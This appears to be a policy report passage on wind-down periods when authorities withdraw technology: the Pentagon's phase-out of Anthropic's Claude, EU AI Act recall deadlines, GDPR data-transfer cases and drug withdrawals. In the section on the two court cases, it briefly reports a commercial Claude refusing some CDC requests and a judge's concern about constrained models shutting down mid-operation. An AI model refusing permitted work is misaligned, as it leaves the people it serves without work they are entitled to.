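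Some of the delay came from passing the instruction down. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo, although the order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its memo to contractors seven weeks after that, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, and in March Davies had given contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors. But a company that first learned of the requirement from the laboratory's memo had 23 days to report every use of Anthropic's products and 54 days to remove them all.

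Contractors also had to find uses they did not know about in other vendors' products. A company could switch models in an afternoon and still be unable to certify that it had removed everything, because the laboratory's memo covered every product and service from Anthropic and its affiliates, not just access to Claude. Turner thought contractors would struggle even to rule out open-source code that had originated with Anthropic.

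Replacement models needed security approval before anyone could use them on classified systems. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". For each new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers had run their own security tests and compared the model's answers with those of people and other models. A rival's model presumably needed similar checks.

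Staff then had to learn how the new model went wrong. Experienced users knew which prompts Claude handled badly and which of its answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that it would be slightly worse early in the change. People would still be looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most customised ways of working. Kahn made this prediction in March, and no public record shows whether errors rose. Her concern suggests that a wind-down should continue for some time after the new system is installed, so that staff can compare the two.

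### How much had moved by the deadline

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he was talking about classified systems, and that all the work on Maven, Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing military intelligence, had moved "months ago". If so, one of the military's most important uses of Claude was among the quicker to replace, perhaps because it had priority and a single large contractor could make the change.

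Michael's figure was a spoken estimate by an official with a stake in the result. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or something else, and the figure does not show how many contractors had removed Claude from their own software.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on the BBC's coverage. The report describes the removal as about two months late, although 5 October was less than six weeks after Hegseth's original date. It attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. It does not say when the Pentagon last used the products, so whether it met its own deadline of 29 September is unclear.

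Opinions of the replacements varied. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than either. An official who used the unclassified GenAI.mil platform told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mostly complained about missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is little evidence of which company's model is better. But it shows that users who move to an approved model may still lose some of what they could do with another product.

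Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whichever company made it. If the department had approved a second model for classified work by February, it could probably have managed with a shorter wind-down. Its agreement with OpenAI, announced within hours of the break with Anthropic, gave it a new supplier but not a system that was ready to use.

### Two courts and an uncertain order

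Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in separate courts. It won one case and lost the other.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ended. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute before her covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered any. Lin permanently blocked the designation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that she did not give Anthropic a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

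On 25 September, four days before the final deadline, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused its terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of important operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

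Katsas's concern seems at odds with the evidence before Lin that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. This is an important difference from Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off for everyone within hours. But a model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it or set up its safeguards. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to resolve the problem. The military used a different version with fewer restrictions, so the incident only modestly supports Katsas's concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more broadly that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier can limit lawful uses.

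Throughout the wind-down, users had to plan around an order that a court might cancel. Switching away from Claude costs money immediately, and a court victory for Anthropic could make that expense pointless. Breaking Defense raised the possibility that a judge would require agencies and contractors to undo much of the work. Officials added to the confusion when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September, "We trust Anthropic", but Michael posted the next day that the company was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

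The chance that Anthropic would win in court was a poor reason for the Pentagon's own units to wait. Lin had made clear in March that the department could change suppliers whatever happened to the designation, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged it to keep Claude. Contractors had more reason to wait, because a favourable ruling might let them use Claude again in at least some of their work. But for a company with large defence contracts, moving early was safer even if it expected Anthropic to win, because an unnecessary move would waste only the money spent on switching, while waiting could end its military business if the ruling went the other way.

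An authority can reduce this uncertainty by justifying the move on grounds that do not depend on the disputed order. Davies's April memo appears to have done this for the Pentagon's own systems. The department wanted to change suppliers, which it could do without proving that Anthropic was a security risk.

### Whether six months contradicted the claim of danger

In its March emergency motion, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring the company to supply Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The lawyer Anthony Kuhn had objected to the designation on similar grounds. Davies's first memo made the contrast starker, because she warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" while the military was using Claude in the war on Iran.

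The Pentagon's best reply is that even if Claude was dangerous, removing it abruptly could have been more dangerous than phasing it out over six months. Before the order, an official told Axios that if the department cut ties there would "have to be an orderly replacement". Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks, and its main task was to sift through intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that had once taken days of analysis. If Claude had disappeared overnight, analysts would have had to slow down or check less.

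But the strength of this reply depends on what the Pentagon feared. In his memo of 2 March, which contained the government's entire rationale in Lin's case, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If the company had been able to do that, keeping Claude through six months of war would have been very hard to justify. The government later backed away from this claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. That risk is fairly easy to manage during a wind-down, because the Pentagon decided when to install a new model and could keep the version it had already tested. The same fact weakened the case for emergency action, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that excused the failure to hear Anthropic first.

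An authority's conduct during a wind-down is better evidence of its fears than the length of the period. The Pentagon did audit its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but government lawyers did not claim that the audit found any. Davies asked for a risk mitigation plan from units that wanted to keep using Claude past the deadline, although any risk of sabotage would also have existed in the months before it. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. This behaviour fits a dispute over terms, or a concern about depending on Anthropic for years, much better than a fear that the company was about to sabotage a military operation.

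## Withdrawal deadlines in the EU AI Act

The Pentagon could set its own deadline for removing Claude and then change it. A national authority acting under the EU AI Act has less freedom, because Article 79 caps its deadlines for risky AI systems at 15 working days. The Act sets no such limit for general-purpose models such as Claude, which the European Commission supervises itself. Neither procedure explicitly requires officials to weigh the harm to people who lose the system, although one rule on time limits comes close to doing so.

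### From suspicion to recall

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no time limit for the evaluation.

If the authority finds a breach, it must order the operator, usually the provider, to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days. If another EU law covering the product has a shorter limit, that limit applies instead. There is no minimum, so an authority could demand action the same day.

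The European Union's general law on market surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), normally requires the authority to give the operator at least 10 working days to respond before it issues the order. In a non-urgent case, a provider could therefore have five weeks or more between the first formal warning and the final deadline, and its customers might hear nothing for the first two weeks.

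The deadline in Article 79 covers corrections as well as withdrawals, so a provider that can repair its system within three weeks may not have to withdraw it. But the article does not make the breach lawful in the meantime. The 15 working days give the provider time to act, and for customers they are closer to a grace period than to a wind-down period.

If the provider does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning sales of the system or recalling it in the authority's own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. For a practice that the Act prohibits, the objection period is 30 days.

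Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices, must also act without waiting for an order. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the Act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. On paper, a provider that discovers a fault itself has less time than one that waits for the authority to find it, but the provider can choose the appropriate remedy, and a repair that starts immediately may still take weeks.

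Deadlines are more flexible for paperwork breaches, such as a missing safety mark or an unregistered system, because *Article 83* lets the authority set any period for fixing them. If the provider still does not comply, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or ban the system's supply, or have it withdrawn or recalled "without delay". A hospital could therefore lose a system that works well because the provider never completed the documents, though the hospital would probably have longer to prepare.

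### Whether authorities must consider the harm of stopping

The market surveillance regulation requires authorities to act proportionately, but it mentions only the harm "resulting from the instance of non-compliance", not the harm that removing a product might do. A hospital could still argue that a sudden recall was disproportionate, because the regulation also binds authorities to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and to EU law generally. This argument would be more useful for narrowing an order than for extending its deadline, since the 15-day limit in Article 79 applies "in any event".

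The regulation gives some support for narrower orders. It calls for withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk where no other effective means would eliminate the risk. If a nurse's check on every score removed the danger from a triage model, the case for recalling it would be much weaker. An authority can also require warnings or set conditions on supply, but only if the danger arises in certain circumstances or for certain users. It could do this for a model that misjudges only infants, but not for one that makes dangerous mistakes about patients of every age.

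The right to be heard belongs to the "economic operator concerned". The AI Act treats deployers as operators too, so a hospital that receives an order directly should have this right. A hospital that loses a service because of an order to its vendor has a weaker claim, and its patients have none. If the matter is too urgent for a hearing, the authority can act first but must then hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

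Authorities can find out who depends on a system by requiring its provider to describe its supply chain and distribution network where this is relevant to compliance. An authority could use the evaluation to list affected hospitals, including those that reach the system through another vendor, but the law does not require it to do so.

### A recruitment tool in 200 companies

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor launches software that ranks job applications, and 200 companies build it into their hiring. An authority finds that the vendor used poor training data and that the software ranks older applicants too low. The authority orders a recall within 15 working days.

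| Step | What the law fixes | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The authority must check compliance, and the vendor must cooperate | How long this takes, and whether anyone asks how the 200 companies use the software |
| Hearing | The vendor gets at least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent | Whether the companies can comment |
| Order | The vendor must act within 15 working days | Whether companies may use the software until the last day, and whether some must stop sooner |
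| Notice to customers | The vendor must inform deployers | How many days' notice they get, and what help with moving |
| Missed deadline | The authority must take provisional measures | How quickly existing use must end |
| Other countries | They have three months to object | What companies there should do while they wait |

Three weeks is very little time for 200 companies to replace the software. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors 23 days just to report where they used Anthropic's products. If the vendor spends the first week trying to repair the software, its customers may have only two weeks to find and test a replacement, and many will approach the same few suppliers.

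This deadline may be acceptable for recruitment software. Companies can read applications themselves or postpone hiring, and older applicants could miss out on jobs every extra day the software is used. A diagnostic system in 200 hospitals is a harder case because stopping it could harm patients, but the authority could not give the hospitals more time under Article 79.

An authority that wanted to allow two months would have to get the extra time another way. It could delay its formal finding, since the evaluation has no deadline, but the system would then keep running without formal restrictions and the hospitals might not know to prepare. It could order a correction, such as having a doctor confirm every result, if that would make the system comply. It might also wait until the provider missed the deadline, then bar new sales and let existing use end later. Article 79 lets it "restrict"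 a system at that stage and sets no date by which use must end. But legislators probably did not intend customers to get more time only when their supplier disobeys an order.

### The separate route for general-purpose models

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 sets no deadline for complying, so the Commission could ask for a model's removal within a day or within a year.

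Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Its AI Office, which does this work, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Model providers also have the hearing rights in the market surveillance regulation, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. In ordinary cases they should therefore have at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission makes its request.

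The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Regnier was describing a power the Commission already had, and Cornelißen reports no order using it. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises developers to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting.

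*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

CCIA Europe, an industry association, objected to this power when it was still a draft. Its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) argued that the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, that stopping a model could affect a broad range of applications built on it, and that providers would have no right to be heard. The objection about hearings is less persuasive if the general hearing rights apply, though in an urgent case the hearing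 could come after the order. The objection about legal authority is stronger, because an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act does not give. A court challenge on this point would leave customers as uncertain as the Pentagon's contractors were.

The same regulation comes closest to imposing a duty to consider dependents, because it requires the Commission to have due regard to "all the interests concerned" when setting a time limit under the AI Act. These could reasonably include a hospital's need for continuous service, although the regulation mainly governs evaluations and fines, and singles out the right to be heard and the efficient conduct of the case. Only the provider can ask for more time. The Commission must then consider whether an extension would hurt its investigation, but is not specifically instructed to consider whether a refusal would hurt the provider's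 customers.

### Two deadlines for similar systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 20, 79, 83 and 93, but it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When the AI Office finds that such a system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to comply "within a reasonable period".

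Two recruitment tools with the same fault could have different withdrawal deadlines. If an independent vendor built one on a rented model, a national authority would have to apply the 15-day limit. If the model's developer built the other, the AI Office could arguably allow months. But the AI Office also has a national authority's powers, including requiring immediate withdrawal, so the developer's customers might instead get less time than the vendor's. The time customers need depends on how they use the tool, not on who owns the underlying model.

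### Longer transitions for whole classes of system

Providers and users get much more time when the law changes for a whole class of systems. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans took effect six months later. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and allowed just over four months before they applied. It also moved several other dates.

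| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
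| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators said they set new dates because the technical standards and national authorities were late, and complying without them would have cost too much. The four extra months for marking content were meant to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". Legislators fast-tracked the Omnibus to beat the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it came into force six days before that deadline. Companies that had prepared for the original date had paid for work they could have postponed.

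Part of the difference between the months allowed after a new ban and the 15 days allowed under Article 79 is easy to justify. A new ban can affect a provider whose conduct was lawful the day before, while an Article 79 order applies to one that has already broken the rules. But this justification rests on the provider's fault, and a hospital that bought a faulty system in good faith needs as long to replace it as one whose system a new law prohibits.

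Older high-risk systems get the most generous treatment. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have an end date, 2 August 2030. This is closer to a standing exemption than to the "grace period" the Omnibus calls it, and it gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements. It also limits what authorities can do about the systems customers have relied on longest. If a recruitment tool from 2025 turned out in 2028 to be treating applicants unfairly, an authority would probably have to stop it under another law, such as data protection law, unless the tool involved a prohibited practice.

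## Grace periods and immediate bans in data protection

Data protection regulators have much more freedom over timing than authorities acting under Article 79 of the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data, or suspend its transfer abroad, and sets no maximum deadline. They have allowed anything from no time to six months, but the time they announced often did not match how long the processing continued. In 2020 European regulators refused companies any grace period for transfers to the United States, but almost three years passed before one of them ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to stop its transfers.

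### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

EU law lets personal data leave Europe only under certain conditions. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country or scheme protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Safe Harbor, which dated from 2000, was such a scheme for US companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles. On 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in a case about US surveillance brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

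European regulators coordinated their response through the Article 29 Working Party (2015). In mid-October it gave the EU and the United States until the end of January 2016 to find a solution, after which regulators would take "all necessary and appropriate actions", possibly including coordinated enforcement. Companies therefore had a grace period of almost four months from the ruling, but the statement called transfers that still relied on Safe Harbor "unlawful", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DPAs ready to take enforcement action if no solution found*. Regulators also kept the right to act on individual complaints before the end of January, so waiting was still risky for companies.

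Many companies switched to standard contractual clauses, model contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Switching needed little engineering. Hamburg's regulator checked 35 international companies and found that most had switched. In June 2016 it fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks company Punica between €8,000 and €11,000 each for switching too late. By then the Commission and the US government had agreed on a successor to Safe Harbor, called Privacy Shield.

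The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too, on 16 July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems. Thousands of US organisations used the scheme, and many were waiting to hear whether they would get another grace period, according to Morgan Lewis' *No grace period after invalidation of EU-US Privacy Shield in Schrems II*. A week later, the European Data Protection Board, the working party's successor, told them that they would not. SCL's *EDPB FAQs clarify the impact of the decision in Schrems II* (2020) reports the board's reason that the court had not kept Privacy Shield in force temporarily, because US law did not protect the data well enough.

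| | Safe Harbor | Privacy Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the ruling | 6 October 2015 | 16 July 2020 |
| Grace period | Until the end of January 2016 | None |
| Main fallback | Contract clauses | Contract clauses, if the company had checked that US law did not undermine them |
| Next adequacy decision | July 2016 | July 2023 |

The board's reason explains why the transfers were unlawful, but not why regulators had to enforce the ruling at once. The court had not kept Safe Harbor in force either, yet regulators had delayed enforcement then. The court also thought ending Privacy Shield would leave no legal vacuum, because Article 49 of the GDPR allows transfers in particular situations, such as with a person's explicit consent. But Bird & Bird's *New EDPB FAQs on Schrems II* notes that the board's earlier guidance interpreted these exceptions narrowly so that they would not become the rule.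 A company that routinely sends data abroad could seldom rely on them.

Companies also heard conflicting advice, as SCL reports that national regulators were telling organisations not to take any immediate decisions even as the board announced that there was no grace period. Many companies turned to contract clauses again, and Google moved its advertising services to them within a month. Others carried on as before. In August 2020 noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, filed 101 complaints about European websites that were still sending visitors' data to Google or Facebook. The first decision on these complaints, from Austria's regulator, became public in January 2022.

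In practice, transfers remained legally doubtful for longer after the 2020 ruling, which had no grace period, than after the earlier ruling, which had one. The end-of-January deadline had pressed the two governments to agree and companies to sign new contracts. In 2020 there was no deadline, and regulators had too many cases to enforce the law everywhere at once.

### Meta's two deadlines

Meta relied on contract clauses to keep sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, began an inquiry in August 2020. The Irish High Court halted the inquiry until May 2021 while it resolved legal challenges. On 12 May 2023 the Data Protection Commission (2023) decided that neither the clauses nor Meta's extra safeguards dealt with the risks the Court of Justice had identified. It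 fined Meta €1.2 billion and issued two orders with different deadlines.

Meta had five months to stop sending new data, a deadline that Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine* gives as 12 October 2023. It had six months to end the unlawful processing, including storage, of data it had sent since July 2020.

Setting the earlier deadline for new transfers makes sense, because otherwise Meta would keep adding to the unlawfully held data while trying to clear it. Clearing the existing data was arguably harder than stopping new transfers. Meta would have had to find almost three years of records and then delete them or move them back to Europe, and users could have lost old photographs and conversations if it made a mistake.

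The Irish regulator had not wanted to issue the second order because it thought that going beyond a suspension would exceed what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary". Two of the 47 other regulators involved disagreed, and the European Data Protection Board required the order. The two regulators had a good point, because a suspension protects a user's future messages but not those already on US servers.

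Meta never had to cut off the data to meet either deadline, because it got a new legal basis for the transfers three months before the first deadline. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted another adequacy decision, which lets US companies receive data if they certify that they follow its rules. Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB's FAQ about the invalidation of the Privacy Shield* (2020) mentions the decision in a later update. Meta had said in May that its services could continue without disruption if a new decision came in time. The decision did not make the earlier transfers lawful or remove the fine.

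The Commission had published a draft of the decision in December 2022, so everyone involved knew that a solution might be close. The five-month period left time for it to arrive, though the Irish regulator did not say that it chose the period for this reason. If it had allowed only one month, Meta would have had to stop its transfers about four weeks before they could lawfully resume. However, a company that expects a legal solution has little reason to prepare for going without one. If the Commission had been a few months late, European users might have suddenly lost service in October.

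### TikTok's six months

The Irish regulator again allowed six months when, on 30 April 2025, it ordered TikTok to suspend transfers of European users' data to China and bring its processing into line with the GDPR. It also fined the company €530 million. TikTok had let staff in China open the data remotely, which counts as a transfer even if the data is stored elsewhere. TikTok appealed, and argued that complying in the meantime would cost billions of euros and disrupt its service. The transfers were due to stop by 29 November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers* (2025), but in June a judge put the order on hold until October.

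On 13 November, after a four-day hearing, Ireland's High Court extended this stay until it had decided the appeal. The judge, Mulcahy (2025), accepted in *2025 IEHC 619* that TikTok's losses would be very large, almost impossible to calculate and hard to recover if it won the appeal. He thought the risk to users over a few months was limited. The regulator had found that TikTok failed to prove the data was safe in China, not that it was unsafe. TikTok also gave uncontested evidence that no Chinese authority had ever sought access to European users' data.

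The regulator's timetable weakened its case. Mulcahy noted that the inquiry had taken more than three years, that the regulator had not used the GDPR's urgent procedure and that it had given TikTok six months to comply. He inferred that the regulator had not considered the risks especially urgent, so a short further delay would not make them much worse. Anthropic used a similar argument against the Pentagon's six-month phase-out. If an authority allows time for the sake of users, it should say so in its order. Otherwise, a court may take the delay as a sign that the danger is small.

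As a condition of the stay, TikTok had to pursue its appeal quickly enough for the court to hear it by March 2026, which stopped the company from gaining time by delaying the case. It also had to tell all its users about the regulator's decision in clear language, which gave them a chance to decide whether to keep using TikTok.

On 30 April 2026, Ireland's Supreme Court dismissed the regulator's appeal against the stay, but it also made such stays harder to get. According to Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*, a company will normally need a strong case that is likely to succeed. Courts should rarely grant a stay if it would substantially endanger the people whom the rules protect. Justice Brian Murray described the expense of complying as a cost of doing business in a regulated industry. A company would need to show something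 more to outweigh the public interest, such as losses clearly and substantially out of proportion to the harm of waiting. The court kept TikTok's stay largely because the High Court had already finished hearing the main case. In future, companies can rely less on the courts to lengthen a wind-down period.

On 3 June the High Court upheld the regulator's findings but decided to set aside its orders and have the regulator reconsider what TikTok must do (Mulcahy, 2026, *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*). According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026), the regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law. It had also failed to explain why TikTok's newer safeguards, known as Project Clover, did not justify a different remedy.

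The stay now matters little because there is no order for it to suspend. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, reports that TikTok can keep transferring data while the regulator reconsiders. At the end of June, 14 months after the original decision, the regulator said only that it would decide "in the coming period" (quoted in The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026)). In practice, a six-month limit has become open-ended permission, although the court agreed that TikTok had broken the law.

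A second inquiry gives some reason to worry about the delay. In April 2025 TikTok told the regulator that some European data had been on servers in China, contradicting its earlier evidence, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The regulator opened the new inquiry that July and inspected TikTok's offices. The amount of data was limited, but the episode shows the danger of relying on a company's account of its own systems when setting an interim period.

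### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, issued an urgent order provisionally limiting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The order took effect immediately, with no grace period. Ten days earlier, a ChatGPT leak had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante also objected that OpenAI gave people too little information and lacked a sufficient legal basis for using their data to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

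Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed seven requirements that OpenAI had to meet by 30 April for the limit to be lifted and the service to return. They covered information for the public, the legal basis for processing, and the rights of both users and non-users. Age checks, which would take longer to build, had a later deadline. The Garante could intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI's changes proved inadequate.

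ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days early. OpenAI had added a form for opting out of data processing and a fuller privacy policy that people could read before signing up, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It made these changes across Europe. The order gave OpenAI a strong incentive to comply because the company was shut out of a national market until it did, and the list of conditions specified exactly what it had to do to return. Anthropic's customers had no such list in June 2026 and could not estimate when Fable 5 would return.

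The evidence on what Italians lost when ChatGPT was blocked is mixed. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with others in Europe. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools to bypass the block rose. Their second, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found that experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks, while beginners briefly wrote more and better code. Any losses seem to have been small and short, as expected for a service only four months old. The same order today would affect many more people who use ChatGPT for work they cannot easily do another way.

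The block did less to address the Garante's objection to training. It protected Italian users from further data collection and put pressure on OpenAI, but it could not undo the training OpenAI had already done. The models kept running outside Italy with whatever they had learned from Italians' data.

### DeepSeek and the difference between new and existing use

South Korea took a gentler approach to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had launched its chatbot app there in January 2025. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, recommended, but did not order, that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed its breaches of Korean law, and the company agreed. New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open to everyone. Two days later the commission publicly advised existing users not to enter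 personal information.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. Existing users never lost the app, so the measure caused much less disruption than Italy's block, but it also protected them much less. The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data without consent to companies in China and the United States. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud business linked to TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. People who kept using the app were apparently still exposed to one of the main violations for almost eight weeks after downloads stopped.

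Blocking new users works best when a danger grows with the number of users, and it gives the authority time to investigate. It does not reduce the danger to individual existing users, and in this case new users could get around the block by using the website.

The Meta orders distinguished between new and existing data rather than new and existing users. They allowed Facebook to keep accepting members but set a date after which it could not send anyone's new data to the United States, no matter when that person had joined. If the Korean commission had ordered DeepSeek in February to stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine, it might have ended that violation without taking the app away from anybody. But it was still investigating what DeepSeek sent and to whom. An authority that does not yet understand the problem may only be able to impose broad measures, which it can replace with a narrower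 order when it knows more.

### Whether a grace period sacrifices people's rights

A grace period allows a company to keep violating people's rights after an authority has established that it is doing so. This is a serious objection in data protection because information can't be reliably retrieved once others have copied it. The Irish regulator made a similar argument against TikTok's stay, saying that the fundamental rights of TikTok's 159 million monthly European users should outweigh the company's losses, and that EU case law required the regulator to suspend transfers once it had found a breach.

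Mulcahy gave the argument considerable weight but did not treat it as decisive. If any risk to fundamental rights were enough to defeat a stay, no company could ever get one, and a successful appeal might come too late to help. TikTok also argued that suspending the transfers would make the service worse for the users the regulator wanted to protect. On this view, those users also have an interest in the transfers continuing for a while, despite the risk to their rights.

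This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it came from TikTok, which had billions of euros at stake. Some users might gladly have accepted a worse app in return for better privacy. Many were young, which the judge said called for particular care. He therefore considered what users knew. TikTok's privacy policy had mentioned remote access from China since December 2022, and he thought the short-term risk would be more acceptable if users also knew of the regulator's findings when they chose to continue. He made clear that telling them could not make an unlawful transfer lawful, which would require each person's explicit and informed consent.

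The protected people are not always users, either. Facebook users may mention friends who have no account, and the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT covered people who had never used it. These non-users bear the risk of a grace period and get nothing from the service. The balance also has to include people whose data is not at issue. TikTok's staff in China faced relocation or redundancy, and Mulcahy said that this harm might be relevant even though it was not a loss to the company.

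The case for a grace period is much stronger for the hospital's triage software than for a video app, because a sudden stop could injure the same children whose records the regulator wants to protect. But this justifies continuing only the processing that triage needs. The vendor could stop using the records to train new models the same day without affecting triage. Telling the parents would be right, but it would protect them less than it protects TikTok's users, who can delete the app if they object.

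## Drug withdrawals, immediate and phased

A drug that harms some patients may be keeping others well, so withdrawing it can also injure people. Drug regulators have given patients from no time to almost three years to change treatment, and the size of the danger does not explain the difference. They allowed the longest period for a painkiller involved in hundreds of deaths a year, but immediately withdrew approval for a drug whose main fault was that it did not seem to work.

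A drug withdrawal usually ends the licence or the supply. Pharmacies and patients keep the stock they already have unless the maker also recalls it. In some cases, patients could keep taking the drug from this stock for a time, even though nobody had officially granted a wind-down period.

### Phenformin's 90 days

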